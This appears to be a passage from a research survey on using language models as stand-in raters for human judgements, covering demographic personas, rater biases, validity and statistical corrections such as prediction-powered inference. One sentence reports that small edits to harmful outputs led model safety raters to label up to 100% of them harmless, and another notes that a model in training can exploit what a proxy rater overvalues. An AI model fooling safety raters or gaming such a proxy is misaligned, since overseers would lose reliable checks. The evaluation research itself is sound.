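People's ratings differ partly by background, and a model's ratings may be closer to those of some groups than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. For each group, it compared the model's probabilities for the five scores with the share of people who chose each score. The distance between the two distributions depends on how much of one would have to move, and how far, to match the other, so an error of two points counts twice as much as an error of one.

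When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters, and matched men's and women's about equally well. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, matched Black raters less well than White raters, by the equivalent of misplacing a further 19% of the ratings by one point. This figure is probably too high, because a group with fewer raters per text has a patchier distribution, which is harder to match. The gaps shrank when the team equalised the number of raters.

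Trying to correct this by giving the model a persona, such as telling it to answer as a Black woman would, often made the problem worse. On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models matched Black raters, Asian raters and women less well when the prompt named the group than when it named no group. The drop was largest for profiles of Black women.

Much of the harm from naming a demographic group in the prompt came from models exaggerating how that group's ratings differ from other people's. Black raters scored comments about 0.2 points more offensive on average than raters as a whole, but naming them in the prompt raised the models' scores by about 0.3 points. Women rated almost exactly like everyone else, yet naming them raised the scores by about 0.16 points. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt evokes a stereotype of the group as easily offended. Base models, which have not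 been trained to follow instructions, matched people less well to begin with, but their ratings moved closer to every group's when the prompt included its profile.

Personas improved the match on politeness mostly because the models had rated the emails too harshly, and adding almost any profile raised their scores. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the scores in the direction in which the profile's group differed from the average.

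Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, are more optimistic about short profiles. They tested every combination of the demographic details in five datasets on five small open models. On toxicity, giving Mistral 7B the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ raised its weighted kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. Long profiles usually made results worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race alone cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

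The finding that one to three details about a rater work best is weaker than it looks. The toxicity dataset has eight details, so there are 92 possible profiles with one to three details but only one with all eight. Picking the best of 92 results will produce a higher figure than a single result by luck alone.

#### Estimating a group's opinion

Results may improve if the model estimates a group's opinion instead of answering as one of its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), GPT models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already judged the 120 comments for themselves. One model estimate was closer to the group's actual percentage than one person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average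 of three to five women's own judgements.

Matching a few human raters is useful but not very demanding. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers is typically off by 23 percentage points, because each woman can only answer yes or no. A model can match them with an estimate that is off by the same amount. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or rarely represented groups. They also think people remain essential when those affected should have a say.

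For a yes-or-no question, the estimated percentage is also a soft label, so this approach can preserve disagreement that a single verdict would hide. It may work in cases where adding rated examples often failed, such as the more disputed tweets in Muscato and colleagues' study.

#### Changing what counts

Cao and colleagues adjust a model's priorities without using a persona. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as specificity and insight, then excluded two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. When two of the remaining models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. For one pair of home workout plans, the 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all found the same plan more specific.

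The team then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a model's overall choices. Suppose answer A is more insightful and answer B is more specific. A wins if insight has a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1, but B wins if the weights are reversed, even though the model's view of each attribute is the same. Replacing a model's own weights with weights fitted to a dataset's labels raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, with improvements for all 21 models.

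Only 9 of the 17 datasets have human labels, so the gain is not purely in agreement with people. Each dataset also gets a single set of weights, which reflects its typical rater and leaves out disagreement among raters. Researchers could fit separate weights for different groups of raters, but Cao and colleagues did not test this. Reweighting can't correct a model's errors in judging an attribute. When models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

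### Length, strictness and favouritism

A model rater's preference about length is a bias only if it differs from people's. The direction of this bias varies. Model raters have a reputation for favouring long answers, but Maia Polo and colleagues found that models scored longer responses lower than people did. The story ensemble also tended to give longer stories lower scores for authenticity and engagement, even when the stories shared a premise. Readers showed no clear preference for longer or shorter stories within either model family. A standard correction that marks down long answers would have made both biases worse.

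Models can be too harsh as well as too generous. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, models gave emails an average politeness score of about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 from people. GPT-3.5 graded essays far too strictly, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave nearly every interview interpretation top marks for coherence. The rating scale can also bias scores, as the −3 to 3 scale did for toxicity.

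Models also often use too little of the scale. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the spread of the models' scores was 69–78% of the human spread on everyday questions and 44% on health questions. Calibration can correct scores that are too strict or too narrowly spread, but it won't fix a model that gives the wrong texts higher scores. When the researchers adjusted the models' scores to match the distribution of the human scores, the angles between the model and human scores changed by at most 0.31°.

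Favouritism towards a model's own family is hard to measure. A model may rate answers from its own family highly because they are good, so researchers need to know whether people rate them highly too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites several studies in which models favoured answers from their own family, and evidence that this favouritism grows when the model being rated was trained on data from a model closely related to the rater.

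Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that models favor answers from their own family. In their health data, two of the three models that wrote the answers came from the same families as some of the raters. The team measured how highly each rater scored its own family's answers, then subtracted the scores that people and the other models gave them. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The test covered only two families, and it can't detect a preference that all models share, because subtracting the other models' scores removes it. The story ensemble's preference for reasoning models may be one that all models share, since the ensemble contained no GPT or DeepSeek models.

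### What happens when texts are chosen to please the proxy?

Selecting texts by a model's scores makes the model's errors matter more. Across a whole set of texts, scores that are too high and too low may cancel out, but the highest-scoring texts are disproportionately ones the model overrated. Human raters will therefore usually rate the selected texts lower than the model did. The risk grows if a writer or a model in training can keep adding whatever the proxy rater overvalues, such as short sentences.

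Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, developed a way to forecast how much human ratings will improve. They start with a set of texts that count equally and gradually give more weight to those with high proxy scores. The strength of the selection, *d*, measures how far the weights have moved from being equal. For gentle selection, the change in the average human rating is about

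gain = *A*√*d* + *Bd*

*A* is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and human scores, and the standard deviation of the human scores. *B* indicates whether the relationship between proxy and human scores gets stronger or weaker as high-scoring texts gain weight. When *A* is positive and *B* is negative, each further increase in selection brings less improvement than one would expect from the correlation alone.

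If the correlation is 0.4 and the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then *A* is 0.28. At a strength of 0.10, the first term predicts a gain of 0.089 points. If *B* is −0.2, the second term lowers the forecast by 0.02 points, to 0.069. So two proxy raters with the same correlation can produce different gains.

In a test with GPT-4o as the proxy rater of news summaries, the team estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the summaries and checked the forecast on the rest. Gentle selection by GPT-4o, at a strength of 0.10, raised the average human rating of the remaining summaries slightly, by 0.068 points. The forecast was off by an average of 0.012 points with both terms and 0.017 points with *A* alone.

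Ordinary use involves much stronger selection than the tests covered. Even generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher score has a strength of about 0.19, nearly twice the limit of the tested range. Choi and colleagues also trained a small model to score highly on one automatic scorer and measured the result with another. The improvement was about half of what the same strength of selection could ideally have produced. No person rated those outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how training affects human ratings. Earlier work they cite found that human ratings can improve, level off or eventually fall as optimisation continues.

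Proxy raters fail most severely when someone deliberately manipulates the text they rate. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a test in which small changes to harmful outputs led models used as safety raters to label up to 100% of those outputs harmless. Ordinary validation would miss this weakness because its texts were not written to fool the rater.

### Does agreement show that the right quality was measured?

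Most evidence for proxy raters is agreement with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such agreement establishes only convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gives similar results to an accepted one. If the human ratings don't measure the intended quality, a model that reproduces them doesn't measure it either.

Their main example is fluency in SummEval, the dataset of news summaries that many studies use to test models. The human raters had to judge whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies gave models different tasks:

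- One study used its own definition, which included spelling and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3.
- Another kept the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem.
- A third gave no definition and asked for a score from 1 to 10, or for the more fluent of two summaries.

All three studies compared models against the same human ratings. A high correlation with those ratings on fluency could mean that the model judged fluency as the raters did, or only that it recognised generally good summaries, which tend to be both fluent and relevant. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models mix up such criteria. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a model's fluency scores correlate more strongly with human fluency ratings than with human relevance ratings.

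A model's scores can also agree with human ratings without predicting what those ratings predict. For example, GPT-4o's scores for Italian metaphors failed to predict brain responses to them.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper based on a selective review, so it can't establish how often these problems lead to wrong conclusions. Its criticism also applies to human evaluation, which relies on many of the same vague definitions. This doesn't excuse proxy raters, because a model trained or tested on poor ratings inherits their faults.

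Researchers sometimes want to measure human opinion itself. Amin and colleagues, for example, define their target as the share of a group that finds a comment toxic. The group's judgements are direct evidence of that share, so a model that predicts them accurately measures the right thing, provided the researchers asked enough people from that group.

Matching human ratings isn't enough to validate a model when the ratings stand in for something else. A teacher who wants clear explanations usually wants students to understand the material, and students can find an explanation clear while misunderstanding it. To validate a model's clarity scores for that purpose, researchers would have to give students the explanations, test what they learned, and check whether the scores predicted the results.

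## How can model and human ratings be used together?

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts to score and can afford only a few hundred human ratings. There are four main ways to divide the work between a model and the human raters.

| Arrangement | What people rate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | A test set, before the main run | The model's bias goes straight into the result |
| Model as one more rater | Every text, with fewer people per text | The model outvotes people when few of them rate each text |
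| Model on selected items | The texts on which the model is less confident | The model is confident and wrong |
| Corrected average | A random sample of the texts | The sample is too small, or not random |

Replacing human raters entirely with a model costs the least. The alternative annotator test can show beforehand whether the model is close enough to the other raters, but a model can agree with people on most items and still distort an average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out the worst case for yes-or-no judgements in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can put a system's score up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. Because it can overrate one system and underrate another, only a gap of more than 20 points between their scores guarantees the right order. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark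 the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the ranking changed considerably, although Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly itself.

### A model as one more rater

Brassard and colleagues tested what happens when a model joins a group of human raters. They used 3,500 explanations justifying answers to common-sense questions, such as whether fog or cloud made some vehicles travel slowly. They chose 28 raters from about 700 Mechanical Turk workers who took a qualifying test. The table shows how agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) changed when GPT-4o replaced one randomly chosen rater out of five, and how well GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the majority vote.

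| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4o | GPT-4o and the majority (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Well written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Relevant | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
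| Contrasts the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Replacing one of five human raters with a model is a lenient test, because only four of the ten rater pairs include the model. Even a weak model therefore can't lower alpha by much. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the study, lowered average alpha only from 0.570 to 0.545. On the "unnecessary information" criterion, GPT-4o's correlation with the majority was just 0.46, but alpha barely changed.

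The team then removed some of the people and measured how well the remaining votes correlated with the majority vote of the original five. Four people's votes had a correlation of 0.91, and adding a model raised it by only 0.004. Adding a model lowered the correlation slightly with three people, but raised it a little with two people (by 0.019) and with one (by 0.016). Two people and a model reached 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people.

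Brassard and colleagues conclude that adding another person always helps more than adding a model. Their method exaggerates the difference, because it compares each person with a majority that includes that person's own vote. Adding the fifth person to a group of four would raise the correlation from 0.91 to exactly 1, however careless that person was.

Ties may also explain why adding the model to groups of three people made the results worse. A fourth vote makes ties possible on a yes-or-no question, and the team settled ties in favour of the better rating. Researchers who add a model to an odd number of people should therefore decide in advance how to settle ties, or use the mean if the criterion has a numerical scale.

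### Which tasks and items can go to a model?

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tell which tasks suit a model before collecting many human ratings. They gave six models ten tasks that people had already done, such as rating summaries of code and judging whether a variable's name fits its value. The prompts usually included three or four rated examples. The table gives the average alpha between pairs of raters for six of the tasks, using the three best models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

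| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a code summary accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is a code summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a sentence describe a cause? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Does a change to the code fix a warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

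Across all ten tasks, the more the models agreed with each other, the more they tended to agree with people (rank correlation 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest running several models first, which costs little. If agreement between the models, measured by alpha, is above 0.5, a model can replace one human rating per item.

Low agreement between models is a useful warning that a task may be unsuitable, as the last two rows show, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that a task is suitable. Eight of the ten tasks pass the 0.5 threshold, and among those eight the correlation drops to about 0.4. On the four criteria for code summaries, agreement between models was 0.68 to 0.76, while their agreement with people was 0.21 to 0.48.

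This problem is likely to be worse on subjective criteria, because models can share a preference that people don't have. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.96 among models and 0.68 among people. A rule based only on agreement among models would classify toxicity as an easy task and miss the disagreement among people.

#### Replacing ratings where the model is confident

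Ahmed and colleagues also selected individual items for replacement, using the probability that GPT-4 gave to its answer. They replaced one human rating per item, starting with the items where this probability was highest, until agreement within the group changed significantly. On seven of the ten tasks, they could replace one rating on every item. That saves a third of the work with three raters per item, but only 9% with eleven. For judging the similarity of two code summaries, they could replace one rating on half of the items, which saves about 17% of the work.

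These savings depend on a lenient standard, because a change too small to detect may still matter. Small samples make changes harder to detect, and the task about variable names had only 40 items. Alpha can also stay the same while the average score changes, so a researcher who wants an average has to check the bias as well.

On most tasks, GPT-4 sometimes contradicted the human majority even on the 10% of items where it was most confident, so its confidence was not reliable enough to justify removing every human rater from an item. Ahmed and colleagues also warn against replacing more than one person per item. Models agree with one another so much that replacing several people would raise agreement among the raters even if the ratings got worse.

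### Correcting an average with a random sample

If the goal is an average rather than a score for each text, people need to rate only a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such a sample to remove a model's average error. For a mean rating, the formula is

corrected mean = model's mean on all texts − (model's mean on the sample − human mean on the sample)

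Suppose a model gives 1,000 chatbot outputs an average score of 4.2. People rate 100 of them, chosen at random, and their average is 3.6. The model's average for the same 100 is 4.1, so it is 0.5 points too high on the sample. The corrected mean is 4.2 − (4.1 − 3.6) = 3.7. (The original version leaves the 100 rated outputs out of the first term, which gives 3.71.)

The same calculation can be written as 3.6 + (4.2 − 4.1). The human ratings alone give 3.6, and the model adds only 0.1, because its scores suggest that the 100 sampled outputs are slightly worse than the full set. If the model's scores are unrelated to people's, that 0.1 is noise.

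Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the model's contribution a weight, λ:

corrected mean = 3.6 + λ × (4.2 − 4.1)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's scores. The researcher estimates the best weight from the sample. That weight is close to 0 when the model's scores predict people's scores poorly, so a bad model does little harm.

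#### How certain is the corrected mean?

Without the weight, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) / *n* + variance of model / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of texts with human ratings (100 in the example) and *N* is the number without (900). The first term usually matters most. It is small when the model's error is about the same on every text, even if that error is large. A model that is always 0.5 points too high is therefore more useful than one that is right on average but whose error varies from text to text.

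The next table assumes that the human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 1. The 100 human ratings alone would have a margin of ±0.20. The last column shows how many human ratings it would take, without a model, to match the margin of the weighted version.

| Correlation between model and people | Margin, no weight | Margin, best weight | Equivalent human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
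| 0.4 | ±0.22 | ±0.18 | 117 |
| 0.7 | ±0.17 | ±0.15 | 179 |
| 0.9 | ±0.11 | ±0.10 | 369 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the unweighted correction is less precise than ignoring the model.

#### Conditions for a valid correction

The texts that people rate must be a random sample of all the texts being averaged. If people rated only the outputs the model was unsure about, the difference of 0.5 would describe those outputs and not the other 900. Newer versions of the method let researchers choose texts based on earlier ratings, but most applications to AI evaluation still assume a fixed sampling scheme, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

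*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the model's scores must also be independent of the human ratings used for the correction. The researcher can't use the 100 human-rated outputs as in-context examples or to choose a prompt. Otherwise, the model may score those outputs more accurately than the rest, and the correction will be too small.

The correction applies only to the average. An output that the model overrated by two points keeps its wrong score, and correcting individual scores requires calibration. A model may also overrate one chatbot and underrate another, so a researcher who compares chatbots needs a sample of human ratings for each.

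### How many human ratings can a model save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for yes-or-no judgements. However many model scores a researcher collects, no unbiased correction of this kind can make a random sample of human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times their number, where *ρ* is the Pearson correlation between the model's judgements and people's. The weighted correction has the same limit on numerical scales. With a correlation of 0.4, 100 human ratings are worth at most 119. This is a realistic figure for some criteria, since Yang and colleagues found median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence in the papers they checked by hand.

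High percent agreement does not guarantee that model ratings will much reduce the number of human labels needed. In the earlier example of 100 comments, the model and people agreed on 89, but the correlation between their verdicts was 0.23. At that correlation, combining the model's ratings with 100 human labels gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 106 human labels alone.

A judge that agrees with people no more often than people approve of the system's answers can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two. For example, this limit applies if people approve of 90% of a chatbot's answers and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues focus on this case because a new model is often better than the model that judges it. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible factor was below two for all six chatbots. In the earlier studies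 they review, the gain was rarely more than 50%.

A better model can save more, but human disagreement limits the savings on subjective criteria. Suppose one person rates each text in the sample, and two people's ratings typically have a correlation of 0.3. Even a model that perfectly predicted average opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.55 (√0.3) with one person's ratings. At most, it could make 100 human ratings as useful as 143. Having several people rate each text raises this limit but uses more of the budget.

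Halving the number of human ratings is useful if ratings cost hundreds of dollars, but a study that needs 400 human ratings for a precise average will probably still need 200 or more when it also uses model ratings.

### Panels of several models

A panel combines the ratings of several models by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity, because the models' individual biases partly cancelled out. The expected reduction would have been about 42% if the models' errors had been equally large and unrelated. However, the deviations were already small, so these reductions amount to only a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale.

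Panels help much less when the models make the same mistakes on the same texts. If every model has a typical error of *σ* and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *c*, the typical error of a panel of *k* models is

*σ* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*) / *k*)

If each model's ratings have a typical error of 0.60 points and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the ratings of three models reduces the error to 0.49 points, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.44. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.42.

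It makes sense to build a panel from models that differ from one another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, more varied models matched human judgement better than a single large model and cost much less. However, a panel does not always beat its best member. In Reese and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three models did no better than Gemini alone.

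The spread of scores across a panel of models is a poor substitute for a soft label, because models disagree far less than people do. A researcher can still use the panel's average as the model score in prediction-powered inference. Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to each model, and the human sample removes the remaining average error.

### What should a study report?

Many studies give no evidence that their model judge agrees with people. Of the 3,334 papers on text generation that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 679 used a model judge, and 254 of those (37%) explicitly compared it with human ratings. Yang and colleagues' figure of fewer than 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, though Vaugrante and Hagendorff quote it as a share of the papers that used a model judge.

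Another 179 papers used both a model judge and human raters but did not compare them. In about three quarters of these, the model and the humans rated at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison would probably have taken little extra work. In a narrower field, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used an automatic judge of any kind, including older metrics, 14 validated it against people.

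Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions for studies that use a model as a judge. They group the questions into five cards:

- Context covers what the scores are for, who will use them and whom errors could affect.
- Evaluation criteria covers how the researchers defined each quality, where the definition came from and what it leaves out.
- Prototyping covers a pilot study on a random sample and some difficult cases, including every model and prompt tried and the reason for stopping.
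- Pipeline covers the exact model version, date of access, settings, full prompt and method of computing the final score.
- Evaluation covers the checks against people or other measures, separate results for different parts of the data, and the harm that wrong scores could do.

Readers could tell from the answers about the pilot study whether a reported correlation is the best of many the researchers tried. The cards come from a review of earlier recommendations, and nobody has yet shown that studies using them produce better ratings. The cards also have no questions about how many people rated each item or how well those people agreed, and readers need both to judge the model's agreement with them.

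For the 1,000 chatbot outputs above, the researchers could report the essential information in one paragraph. They would give the model version, the prompt and the number of alternatives tried, then explain how they recruited the raters, how many rated each of the 100 outputs, and how well the raters agreed. For each criterion, they would report the model's bias, mean absolute error and correlation with the human scores, followed by the corrected mean of 3.7 and its margin of error. They should also publish each person's ratings, not just the averages. Ahmed and colleagues had difficulty finding public datasets that still contained individual ratings, and without these nobody can later compute a soft label or a fair human benchmark.
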